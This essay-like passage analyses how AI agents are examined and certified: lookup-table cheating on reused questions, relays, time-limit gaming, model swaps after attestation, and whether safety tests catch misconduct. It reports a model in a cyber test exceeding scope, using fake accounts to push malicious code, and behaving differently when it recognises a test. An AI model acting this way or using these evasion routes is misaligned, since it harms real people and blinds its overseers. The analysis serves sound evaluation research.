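The team prepared four sets of reports in each of five subjects, such as biochemistry and cybersecurity. Each set has three linked reports, and each report has three questions. A session uses one set and draws one question for each report, so the paper counts

5 × 4 × 3³ = 540 possible sessions

and concludes that nobody could feasibly work out the answers in advance. But all 540 sessions reuse the same questions. By a calculation from the paper's own figures, which the team does not make, the number of question and answer pairs is only

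5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180

A simple web client with a 180-row table of answers would pass every session of *aCAPTCHA* in the form the team tried. The reports refer to one another, but each question has the same answer in every session that includes it. The server also draws all three linked questions from a static pool before the first round, so nothing the examinee does affects what comes next.

Adding questions makes the number of sessions look much more impressive than the protection it provides:

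| Questions per report | Possible sessions | Rows in a complete table |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 540 | 180 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 600 |
| 100 | 20 million | 6,000 |

A cheat could build the 180-row table using a strong agent that gets through all three rounds each time. The table would pass about 59% of new sessions after 100 sessions, and about 91% after 200. Each new round also confirms that the previous answer was right. An operator could avoid this by marking the whole session only at the end.

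To address leaks, the team first suggests that operators keep the reports private, prepare more of them, and retire a set once it has been exposed. These defences are standard for a fixed pool and have the usual drawbacks.

The team also suggests having one model write a new challenge for each session and a second model answer it, so that the examiner can discard ambiguous questions. This would defeat a lookup table, but the trial used prepared reports, so it did not test the quality of fresh ones. The operator would also have to pay for a new challenge whenever anyone asked to take the test.

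Two members of the team, Xu and Li (2026), later tried a cheaper compromise in *Proof-of-Agentness*. They used a program to fill prepared reports with new names and values, and asked one question about each report. Eight language models, mostly small and cheap, answered 85% to 100% of 100 questions correctly. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

The scripts used general tricks, such as choosing the text nearest to the question's keywords, rather than rules written for these reports. Xu and Li concede that anyone who knew their library of 40 templates and 291 questions could pass with fixed rules, and that repeated challenges may gradually reveal the library. Their results therefore show that the questions defeat generic scripts, but not that they would defeat a script whose author had studied a few dozen examples.

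### Several rounds reduce luck

Requiring several rounds helps keep out programs that pass by luck, even if the questions don't adapt to the examinee. A script that answers 21% of questions correctly has a 91% chance of passing a one-question test within ten attempts. The table below uses the accuracies that Xu and Li measured and assumes that answers are independent.

| Correct answers required | Better script (21%) | Weakest model (85%) | Average model (96.5%) |
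|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 21% | 85% | 96.5% |
| 3 out of 3 | 0.9% | 61% | 90% |
| 4 out of 5 | 0.8% | 84% | 99% |

Requiring agents to pass four out of five rounds keeps out the script about as well as requiring three out of three, and it rejects far fewer honest agents. This leniency is harder to allow when rounds are linked, because an agent that names the wrong enzyme in round one will probably misread the reports that follow. The operator could correct the agent before the next round, but that would reveal the answer to anyone harvesting answers.

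### Relays and time limits

An interactive probe does not stop a weak agent from relaying each report and question to a strong model, with the whole exchange kept in one conversation. Xu and Li want evidence only that a language model took part, so a relay meets their requirement, and it at least makes the applicant use some computing. But a marketplace that wants competent agents would wrongly pass the weak one.

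A shorter time limit is unlikely to help. In Xu and Li's test, a program called the models directly, and their median times were between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds. Claude Code took a median of 7.1 seconds per round in the earlier trial, even though its reports were shorter. The models and questions differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but a relay may well be faster than an honest agent because it skips deciding how to use tools. Most honest agents also send every question to a model hosted by another company, so the operator has no obvious way to tell them from relays by timing.

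A tight time limit rejects slow honest agents. Two of the 20 Claude Code sessions included a round that took longer than 15 seconds, and the Nankai team accepts that agents with small models or slow providers may fail. It estimates that any limit between 16 and 89 seconds would admit fewer than 5% of people and, judged on speed alone, more than 95% of agents. That range doesn't account for people with chatbots, who could easily paste the report into a chat window and copy back the answer within 89 seconds.

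The operator also has to prevent applicants from extending the time limit. To be fair to agents with slow connections, the *aCAPTCHA* server subtracts network delay from each response time. According to the published procedure, it measures this delay once, as the gap between accepting a connection and receiving the first request. A client that waited a minute before sending that request would apparently gain an extra minute in every round. Capping the delay that the server subtracts would solve this.

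An applicant may also use a model only for the test and leave the rest to a script. Xu and Li's challenge used an average of 1,647 tokens. If one pass allowed 1,000 posts, that would be less than two tokens per post. They note that more frequent challenges would raise this number, but honest agents would have to use the extra tokens too.

An operator could instead watch how applicants use a site. Xu and Li recorded people, scripts and agents doing three shopping tasks, and trained four classifiers on features such as clicks, scrolling and pauses. On tasks left out of training, the classifiers identified the type of visitor correctly 95.8% of the time on average. But the same scripts and agents appeared in both training and testing, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise those particular programs. Xu and Li also warn that a script could imitate an agent's behaviour.

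### What live games cost

Games with live opponents come much closer to interaction that a lookup table can't handle. In poker, the cards are random and the opponent's moves are hard to predict, so a player rarely meets the same situation twice.

In 2025, Kaggle and Google DeepMind launched Game Arena, a site where AI models play against each other. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and deception, would join chess. Kelly writes that games are attractive partly because they get harder as the competition improves. Game Arena ranks models and doesn't admit agents to anything, but it gives some idea of the resources a live test needs.

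Kang and Aaron report that Kaggle needed about 400,000 hands for the poker comparison to reach statistical significance, though they don't give the significance level. Each hand takes many turns by the models. For chess, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a system with more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a full ranking would take more than 4,500 matches.

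Kaggle reduces the number of games with Bradley–Terry methods, which give each model *i* a strength *p*ᵢ and estimate its chance of beating model *j* as

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Two models that have seldom met can then be compared through their results against others.

Poker testers can also remove some of the luck from the results. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against a very strong poker program and used a method called AIVAT to adjust each result for luck. AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a tester needs only about a tenth as many hands.

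Even then, the best models were too close to rank. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard deviation of 3, and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8, with a standard deviation of 3.7. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) The GPT-5.4 run cost $1,915 and took 636 hours, more than seven minutes per hand. The three best results all came from settings that averaged over 90 seconds per hand, so a one-minute limit would have excluded the strongest players.

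An entry examination only has to separate good agents from bad ones, which takes fewer hands than ranking the best agents. A program that always folds when it can lost 64.6 big blinds per hundred hands. If the pass mark were a loss of 40 big blinds per hundred hands, and the results were roughly normally distributed, a 500-hand test would correctly pass GPT-5.3 and fail the folding program about 99% of the time. But at the rates Provost and colleagues report, testing GPT-5.3 on 500 hands would cost about $100 and take 45 hours unless the operator ran many hands at once.

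The folding program also lost less than four of the language models did. It did only negligibly better than GPT-4o, which lost 64.9, but GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning lost 107.9. Poker has far too many possible situations for a complete table of answers, yet a nearly empty table still did better than some language models. An interactive test therefore needs the null-agent check as much as a written one does.

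An agent that plays poker well may not be the one an operator wants. Aaron said that some newer models play worse because they are more averse to risk, but the operator of a marketplace for bookkeeping agents might prefer a risk-averse model.

### How well repeated runs agree

An agent may pass a multi-step test one day and fail it the next, even if the test uses no cards or dice. Each step affects the ones after it, so a small early difference can change the whole run, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains. Some of the variation comes from outside the agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous tasks, tool errors and delays among the causes.

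The largest measurement comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Each agent went through the whole benchmark ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The results still varied when the model's temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choices.

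Results on individual tasks varied much more. The table shows two of the agents they tested.

| Agent's model | Solved on an average attempt | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together, so it must solve some tasks reliably and others almost never. Still, five attempts would include both successes and failures on about 37% of its tasks and 27% of Devstral-2's. An operator that counts the best of five attempts would therefore score both agents well above what a customer should expect from a single job.

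More capable models are not necessarily much steadier. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in GAIA and a customer-service section of τ-bench. They measured consistency on a task as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Average consistency was low for every model, and the smaller models often did as well as the larger ones or better.

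Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Such errors are another drawback of simulated environments, since an operator has to check the rules, the database and the expected outcome of every task.

Averages over many simulated conversations are usually steadier than single results. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) reports three repeats of a test with 20 simulated users, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 2.83 percentage points. But one of the eight comparisons showed a larger difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash originally scored 26.5% on a version of the test called "always ask", then between 30.6% and 32.9% in the repeats. A test may therefore be less repeatable than three similar results suggest.

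Inconsistency may be a warning sign. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes earlier research in which agents took an average of between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten attempts at the same question. Less consistent behaviour predicted failure. An operator that can see an applicant's actions could repeat a few tasks and compare the actions across attempts, as well as checking the answers.

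An exam with only a few interactive tasks distinguishes strong agents from weak ones less reliably, though operators may be tempted to use few because the tasks are expensive. Suppose a strong agent completes 80% of tasks and a weak one completes half. With 16 tasks and a pass mark of 12, the strong agent passes about 80% of the time and the weak one 4%. With four tasks and a pass mark of three, the strong agent passes 82% of the time and the weak one 31%. Making each of the four conversations longer doesn't solve this, because the rounds within a conversation are not independent and one early mistake can spoil the rest.

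## What does a capability attestation prove?

A thorough interactive test costs too much for every operator to give it to every applicant. Instead, one examiner could run the test properly and sign a capability attestation, and other operators would only have to check the signature. How much an attestation proves depends on what the signer checked, and several systems that look like attestations don't test ability at all.

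### Claims and signed requests

The weakest evidence is an agent's description of itself. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills and how to call them. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) points out that the card has no field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim goes out of date. An excellent contract-reading agent and a terrible one can publish identical cards. A caller who downloads a card from an agent's website can be fairly sure that whoever controls the website put it there, but can't tell whether it is true.

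Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, addresses the separate question of who sent a request. The company running an agent publishes a public key on its own web domain, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A site that receives a request fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the sender held the domain's private key.

Tencent documents a similar scheme in which the agent signs a string containing its identifier, the address it is calling, a hash of the message, the time and a single-use random value. The check fails if anyone alters the message or sends it again. A valid signature shows that the signer has the key. Tencent says the purpose is to prove that "this is still the same Agent", but a different program would also pass if the owner gave it the key.

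Other schemes add information about authority. Vouched's signed requests also show that somebody has authorised the agent to take the action, according to its *Proof Verification*. A draft standard, IETF's *draft singla agent identity protocol 03*, requires every action to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. This could help an operator reduce harvesting, because the operator could limit retakes per owner instead of per agent. But identifying the company that runs an agent doesn't show that the agent is capable.

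### A signed test score

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that attaches test results to an agent's identity. An issuer examines the agent and signs a credential, which the agent can show to others. The paper's sample credential lists a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a public benchmark for agents. It also contains four scores for separate skills, a link to the full report and a hash of the test data.

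Before signing the credential, the issuer confirms who controls the agent, tests the model it claims to use, sends trial queries to its tools and runs the benchmark. An agent that later receives the credential sends the holder a random value to sign. It then checks both the holder's and the issuer's signatures and the expiry date, and confirms that the credential belongs to this holder and that the issuer is on its list of trusted issuers.

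If all of this succeeds, the recipient knows that a trusted issuer gave this score to the holder of this key, but not whether the score was deserved. The security proof by Xu and colleagues assumes that issuers do their job correctly. Even an honest issuer that uses a public benchmark with available answers can give a high score to a lookup table. The hash in the credential shows which test data the issuer used, but not whether the agent had seen the data before.

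The sample credential illustrates how little a recipient can learn about a credential's contents from a valid signature. The visible part of its data hash, e3b0c44, matches the start of the hash of an empty file under the same method, so it is presumably a placeholder. But if an issuer signed that credential, a recipient who checked only the signatures, names and dates would accept it.

Xu and colleagues add a live check, because an old credential cannot show whether an agent is working now. The recipient sends a new piece of text and asks the agent to summarise it, look up the date and calculate the text's hash within a time limit. A stored reply would fail because the text is new, but an agent that relays the task to another system would pass, and so might one that is bad at everything except short summaries. The check shows that something at the other end can follow instructions and call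 two tools, which is much less than the benchmark score is supposed to show.

### What a signature adds to a test

A signature prevents anyone from inventing or changing a score. This is useful, but at most it preserves the original result.

Take the earlier examination with 16 questions and a pass mark of 12. A strong agent passes 98% of the time and a weak one 4%. If half of the applicants are strong, then 96% of those who pass are strong:

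98 / (98 + 4) ≈ 96%

Suppose the weak agents now share a table built from ten harvested sittings of a 200-item pool. They pass 74% of the time, so the share of strong agents among those who pass falls to

98 / (98 + 74) ≈ 57%

The signature is equally valid whether the agent worked out its answers or reused cached ones, so an operator who sees only signed passes cannot tell which happened.

Capgent, a small project that gives agents a signed token for solving a challenge, is an extreme example. Its software kit includes a parser that can usually read the instructions without a language model, so an ordinary script could probably get a real token, even if tokens are impossible to forge.

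Signing can make a weak test more dangerous. If twenty marketplaces accept the same credential, a cheat who passes once can enter all of them. A false pass is then worth about twenty times as much, though the test is no harder to cheat.

### Proof that particular software ran

The strongest kind of attestation discussed here relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that other programs on the machine cannot read or alter. When software starts inside it, the hardware calculates a hash of the software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote party can then confirm that this exact software ran in a protected environment.

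The hardware would correctly certify a lookup table, because it does not test whether the software is any good. It also measures only what is inside the protected area. Many agents consist of a small program that sends questions to a model on another company's servers, and a hardware proof for such an agent covers the program but not the model.

Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, propose combining hardware proofs with a test of ability. TessIndex is a registry for agents and tools, with a website's ordinary database for most information and a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, for the records that matter most. An agent goes through these steps:

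1. Its creator submits the code, a description and a list of claimed capabilities.
2. The creator sets up an "agent contract" on the blockchain, which lists the checks the agent must pass. The checks come from a shared library. Each one defines what evidence the agent must produce and how to judge it.
3. The agent carries out a sample task inside protected hardware.
4. A group of verifiers collects the evidence and applies the checks. If they agree, and the hardware proof is valid, the registry records the result and marks the agent "Verified".

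Goenka and colleagues define the status as showing that the agent can produce checkable outputs for its declared type of task in an authenticated environment. That is narrower than what a customer might take "Verified" to mean. The evidence is a single task, and the creator chooses the checks. Judging by their names, the three checks in one sample record cover a payment method, whether the service responds, and a statement about compliance. An agent could pass the first two without being able to do any useful work.

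### Would a stored output pass?

I think an agent with a stored answer would pass in TessIndex if the applicant knew the sample task in advance and the check looked only at the output. The applicant would put the answer in the agent before submitting it. The protected hardware would run the agent, which would return the stored answer. The verifiers would find that the answer met the requirements, and every signature would be genuine. Goenka and colleagues do not say whether the task changes between applicants or stays secret until the run.

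TessIndex can require receipts for the steps an agent takes, such as proof that it contacted a particular website, which could make it harder to pass with a stored answer. But a program could make the required call, ignore the reply and return its stored answer anyway. The check would stop this only if the correct answer depended on something new in the reply, such as a price that changes every minute.

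Goenka and colleagues protect against replay by tying each proof to one task and one occasion, so an applicant cannot submit last month's proof again. But a lookup table can still pass, because it produces a new proof of an old answer. The other safeguards, such as choosing verifiers at random and making them deposit money, protect against dishonest verifiers, but an honest verifier watching a lookup table would also approve it.

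The registry has one advantage over an ordinary examination because it receives the agent's code, which a reviewer could search for stored answers. Goenka and colleagues do not describe such a search, and it might fail, as OB-1's encrypted solutions on Terminal-Bench suggest. They leave attacks such as fake capability claims and the replay of expired attestations to future work, along with any measurement of the system's performance.

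### Evidence that the applicant chooses

*Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) says that on Infinite, the research network for agents, an agent that claims it can design proteins must demonstrate this before it posts in the relevant communities. Infinite's registration instructions require something much simpler.

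According to lamm-mit's *Infinite*, the project's own guide, an applicant chooses a query, runs it with one tool, and submits the tool's name, the query and the result. In the guide's example, an agent claims to use three scientific tools but gives evidence for only one, a search for "protein folding" in PubMed, a public database of medical research. A shorter example in the same guide contains no search results, only a field that marks the search as successful. If the server accepts that example as printed, an agent can meet the requirement just by stating that its search succeeded.

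SkillsMP's *infinite*, a page that reposts the skill file for agents, has somewhat stricter instructions. The agent must run a real search and submit PubMed's full response. A few lines of ordinary code, which the page supplies, can do this. Anyone can also save one response and give it to a thousand other applicants. Infinite's server could repeat the search and compare the results, which would expose invented responses but not copied ones.

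Letting the server choose a new query each time would stop the copying. But the applicant would then prove only that it can search PubMed, which anyone with an internet connection can do. To support a claim about protein design, Infinite would have to set a protein design problem.

NovaRail, a small service, avoids part of the problem. Its *Check a passport* explains that the service sends a task to the agent's address and watches the output arrive, and doesn't count outputs that the owner hands in. This ties the answer to the address under test, but a stored answer would still work if NovaRail sent everyone the same task.

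ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, describes a "validation registry" in which an agent's owner asks a validator of the owner's choice to check some work. The validator replies with a number from 0 to 100, and the registry stores it. A reader can confirm which validator gave which number, and when. ERC-8004 leaves the validator's methods and incentives to others, and it states that it cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work.

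The registry can also report an average across validators. Suppose an owner sets up nine validators that each give a score of 100, and one independent validator gives 10. The average is 91. A reader can, and probably should, limit the average to validators it trusts.

### The market for lemons

Mittal draws on the economist George Akerlof to explain why it matters that false claims are so easy to make. In 1970, Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Buyers offer the price of an average car, which is too low for owners of good cars. Those owners leave the market, so the average car gets worse and the price falls further.

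In one of Mittal's examples, reliable agents get 92% of tasks right and unreliable ones get 55%. If half of the agents are of each kind and all make the same claims, a buyer can expect about 73.5% accuracy and will pay accordingly. A reliable agent costs more to build and run but earns no more, so its owner has no reason to keep paying for the extra quality. Over time, average accuracy in the market falls towards 55%.

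A test can prevent this if it costs too much to cheat. Suppose buyers pay *g* more for an agent they believe is reliable. Let *h* be what the test costs a reliable agent, and *h* + *c* what it costs an unreliable agent to fake a pass. Reliable agents will take the test, and unreliable ones will stay away, when

*h* ≤ *g* and *h* + *c* > *g*

If the test costs reliable agents almost nothing, this becomes Mittal's main condition, *c* > *g*. Honest sellers gain when sustaining a false claim costs more than it earns.

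Mittal proves these results for a simplified market and illustrates them with a simulation, but the simulation uses reliabilities he chose and doesn't run any language models. The paper also assumes that owners know how good their agents are. In practice, some owners will overclaim because they overrate their agents, and a penalty for lying won't do much to deter them.

The most important assumption for examinations is that faking a pass costs more than earning one, so that *c* is above zero. When an examination reuses its questions, faking can cost less. A reliable agent might spend two dollars on model calls to work out the answers, while a program that looks them up in a shared table spends a fraction of a cent, which makes *c* about minus two dollars. When *c* is negative, the two conditions can't both hold, because a test cheap enough for reliable agents is even cheaper for cheats. Raising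 the entry fee doesn't help, since everyone pays it.

A fee does make the table expensive to build. Suppose each sitting costs $10, a false pass is worth $50, and a cheat needs 30 harvested sittings to build a table good enough to pass. Ignoring the cost of the answers, each cheat pays $10 for its own sitting plus a share of the $300 for harvesting.

| Cheats sharing the table | Cost to each | Profit from a $50 false pass |
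|---|---|---|
| 1 | $310.00 | −$260.00 |
| 7 | $52.86 | −$2.86 |
| 8 | $47.50 | $2.50 |
| 100 | $13.00 | $37.00 |

A test that would deter a single cheat can therefore fail once eight cooperate. Mittal accepts that the problem may have no solution at this level if nobody can build a credible challenge, or if agents can easily discard their identities. An operator can raise *c* by using new questions, or by attaching serious consequences to a bad reputation after admission.

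### When the model changes after the test

Even a perfect test can't prevent model substitution. An agent's owner can pass with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. The company that supplies the model can also update or replace it without telling the owner, while the agent's code stays the same.

| Attestation | After somebody swaps the model |
|---|---|
| Agent card | Unchanged unless the owner edits it |
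| Signed request | Still valid, because the key is the same |
| Signed test score | Still valid until it expires or the issuer withdraws it |
| Hardware proof, model hosted elsewhere | Unchanged, because the protected software is the same |
| Hardware proof, model inside the protected hardware | A new proof shows that the software has changed |

Only the last of these reveals the swap by itself, and only if somebody asks for a new proof. It also requires the model to run inside the protected hardware. The largest commercial models run on their developers' servers, so the developers would have to provide the proof.

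Asking the agent which model it uses doesn't help much. As on Kaggle, the model name in Capgent's sample code is text that the applicant fills in.

AgentDID checks which model an agent uses by looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text some models write. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and checks the reply for the claimed model's pattern. This works only if the model's developer has added a watermark and published a way to detect it. An agent could still pass by sending that one prompt to the claimed model and using a cheaper model for everything else. Xu and colleagues treat the model as a fixed property that the issuer checks before signing, so their later live checks don't repeat the test.

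Another approach is to compare the text an agent produces with text from the real model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined several such methods. Methods that used only the text had trouble detecting substitutes that differed slightly from the real model, such as a compressed version of it, and substitutes that providers used for only some requests. The probabilities a model assigns to each word gave stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

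An operator that cares mainly about competence could repeat the examination, but a short examination would miss most swaps. If the original model gets 90% of questions right and the substitute gets 80%, the substitute scores at least 12 out of 16 about 80% of the time. With 200 questions, an operator that investigates any agent scoring 170 or less would catch about 97% of substitutes and wrongly suspect about 2% of unchanged agents.

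Partial substitution is much harder to catch. If the owner sends one request in ten to the cheaper model, the agent's overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89%. The operator would need about 15,000 questions to detect that drop as reliably. Customers on average would hardly notice it either, but a customer whose request went to the weaker model might.

### Expiry dates, versions, logs and bonds

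The proposed remedies mostly limit how long a false attestation can last, or make it expensive to sign one. Mittal would replace the simple list of skills with a more specific claim. His example claim states that an agent, using version 3.2 of its underlying system, summarises certain contract clauses with a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark. The claim is valid for 30 days.

An expiry date limits the time a swap can mislead people to 30 days, if renewal involves a real test. But renewals give cheats more chances to harvest questions. If 100 agents renew every month, they sit the examination 1,200 times a year, and 30 sittings were enough to reveal 92% of a 200-item pool. An operator that shortens the expiry period therefore needs to replace its questions faster.

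Version binding cancels an attestation when the agent changes. TessIndex gives every update to an agent's record a new version and a new hash, so a customer can find out which version the verifiers tested. This covers only changes that the creator records, so if a model supplier replaces the model without notice, the record and its hash stay the same. Goenka and colleagues also describe automatic updates to registered agents. The update process checks the creator's signature, but they don't mention repeating the sample task, so a customer would be wise to check which version earned the "Verified" status.

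A public log would help people catch dishonest examiners. Mittal models it on Certificate Transparency, a system of public records for the certificates that identify secure websites. Website owners can use those records to see when somebody has issued a certificate in their site's name, although the system doesn't prevent bad certificates. A log of attestations would let anyone compare an examiner's scores with how the agents performed later. If it included failed attempts, people could also see which agents had passed only after many attempts.

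Mittal also wants examiners to publish a transcript with the benchmark, the random seed and the agent's answers, so that anyone can repeat the test. An examiner who made up a score would then risk exposure. He concedes that this would not catch an examiner who chose questions that favoured the agent.

Publishing the transcript also publishes the questions, which people can then use to build a lookup table. As a compromise, the examiner can put a hash of the transcript in the log immediately and release the transcript once the questions are retired. The hash reveals nothing useful about the questions, but it stops the examiner from changing the transcript unnoticed.

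A bond gives the examiner something to lose. The examiner deposits money, and a customer harmed by a false attestation receives some of it if an audit shows that the score was inflated. Suppose an examiner can earn $50 by signing a false score, and audits catch one false score in twenty. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if the bond is more than $1,000:

50 / 0.05 = 1,000

Bonds and transcripts work well against an examiner who invents a score, but badly against an agent that has memorised the answers. An auditor who repeats the questions will get the same excellent result, so the examiner will keep the bond. The auditor has to ask something new to find out whether the agent can do the work.

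## Can an examination measure trustworthiness?

New questions can show whether an agent does the work or only remembers the answers, but they are less help in judging whether it will behave honestly. An agent that can't reconcile invoices will fail an invoice test however much its owner wants it to pass, whereas an untrustworthy agent can pass a test of trustworthiness by behaving well when that is to its advantage. For example, an agent that would leak customer data for its owner's benefit can easily keep the data private during a half-hour examination.

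### Safety questions with obvious answers

A multiple-choice item might describe a support agent that finds a stranger's bank details in an old message. The agent can post the details on a forum, use them to pay for a subscription, or leave them alone and tell the operator. Any current language model will choose the last option. A short script could also pick it by looking for the option that mentions telling somebody.

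Suppose 80% of applicants are trustworthy. If 99% of the trustworthy agents and 97% of the untrustworthy ones pass an examination made of such items, the share of trustworthy agents among those that pass is

(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.97) ≈ 80.3%

The operator has learned almost nothing, whereas a competence examination with the numbers used earlier raised the share of strong agents from 50% to 96%, because weak agents seldom passed it. Operators would also learn little from Kaggle's proposed safety exams if those exams used questions like this one. Harder questions would mostly test knowledge of the rules, which is a kind of competence.

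An incident in July 2026 showed how far a model's answers can differ from its conduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

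Researchers at AISI then recreated the situation in simulation and also asked the model about it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results. A written question about the same situation would therefore have got the right answer from a model that often did the wrong thing. The original test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the 9 runs in 43 don't show how often a bookkeeping agent would misbehave.

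### What agent-safety benchmarks measure

Several research teams have built safety benchmarks with more realistic items. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on up to 22 models released by nine developers in 2024 or 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads a record of what an agent did and decides whether it was unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks on request.

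R-Judge's main score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527:

2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.690

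That score is higher than those of five of the 21 models that gave usable verdicts, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Two of the other models made very different errors but had similar scores. Llama-3.1-8B called 96% of the safe records unsafe, while o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of them but missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. F1 works out at about 0.70 for both. A simple remedy is to average a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones. The constant answer then scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

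The benchmarks also ranked models very differently. All the scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | Harmless records recognised (R-Judge) | Resistance to hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Avoidance of harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

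The benchmarks test different behaviours, so Wang and colleagues don't treat this disagreement as a fault. But an operator could pick quite different agents depending on which safety score they used. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed these three benchmarks, perhaps partly because it was too weak to carry out the harmful tasks.

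The audit then compared safety with general ability, using two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, so R-Judge partly measures how capable a model is. But more capable models weren't reliably better behaved. Among the original 21 models, the combined knowledge score had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. After the team added newer models, the correlation was −0.16 across 40 models.

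The AgentHarm safety score did predict how well models resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues take the correlation as evidence about that behaviour and not about safety in general.

The paper acknowledges several limits. Each model ran only once per benchmark, the knowledge tests don't measure planning or tool use, and the fictional scenarios and jailbreak prompts are stand-ins for real harm. Small samples also gave a misleading result at first. Among seven models, those that did well at recognising harmless records tended to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Safety scores showed no link to success at customer-service tasks once general knowledge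 was accounted for, but with about 20 models, only a very strong link could have been detected reliably.

### When the model recognises the test

A test of how an agent behaves, rather than how it says it should behave, has another weakness if the agent can tell that it is being tested. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models.

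In the worst case, an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it misbehaves on a share *q* of ordinary occasions and recognises a share *r* of tests, the examiner will see misconduct at a rate of

*q* × (1 − *r*)

If *q* were 10% and *r* were 95%, the examiner would see misconduct in 0.5% of tasks. A test of 100 tasks would then have only a 39% chance of catching the agent at least once, whereas it would almost certainly catch an agent that behaved the same way everywhere.

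Being good at recognising tests doesn't make Mythos 5.2 such an agent. As cheema points out, a model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic has some evidence on whether this awareness affects behaviour. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the judge linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. That was the case in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. But the score doesn't show whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

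In AISI's replications, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Believing that it was in a test seems to have made its conduct worse, or at least given it an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought the situation was simulated. That seems right, since an agent that wrongly decides a customer is simulated could do real damage.

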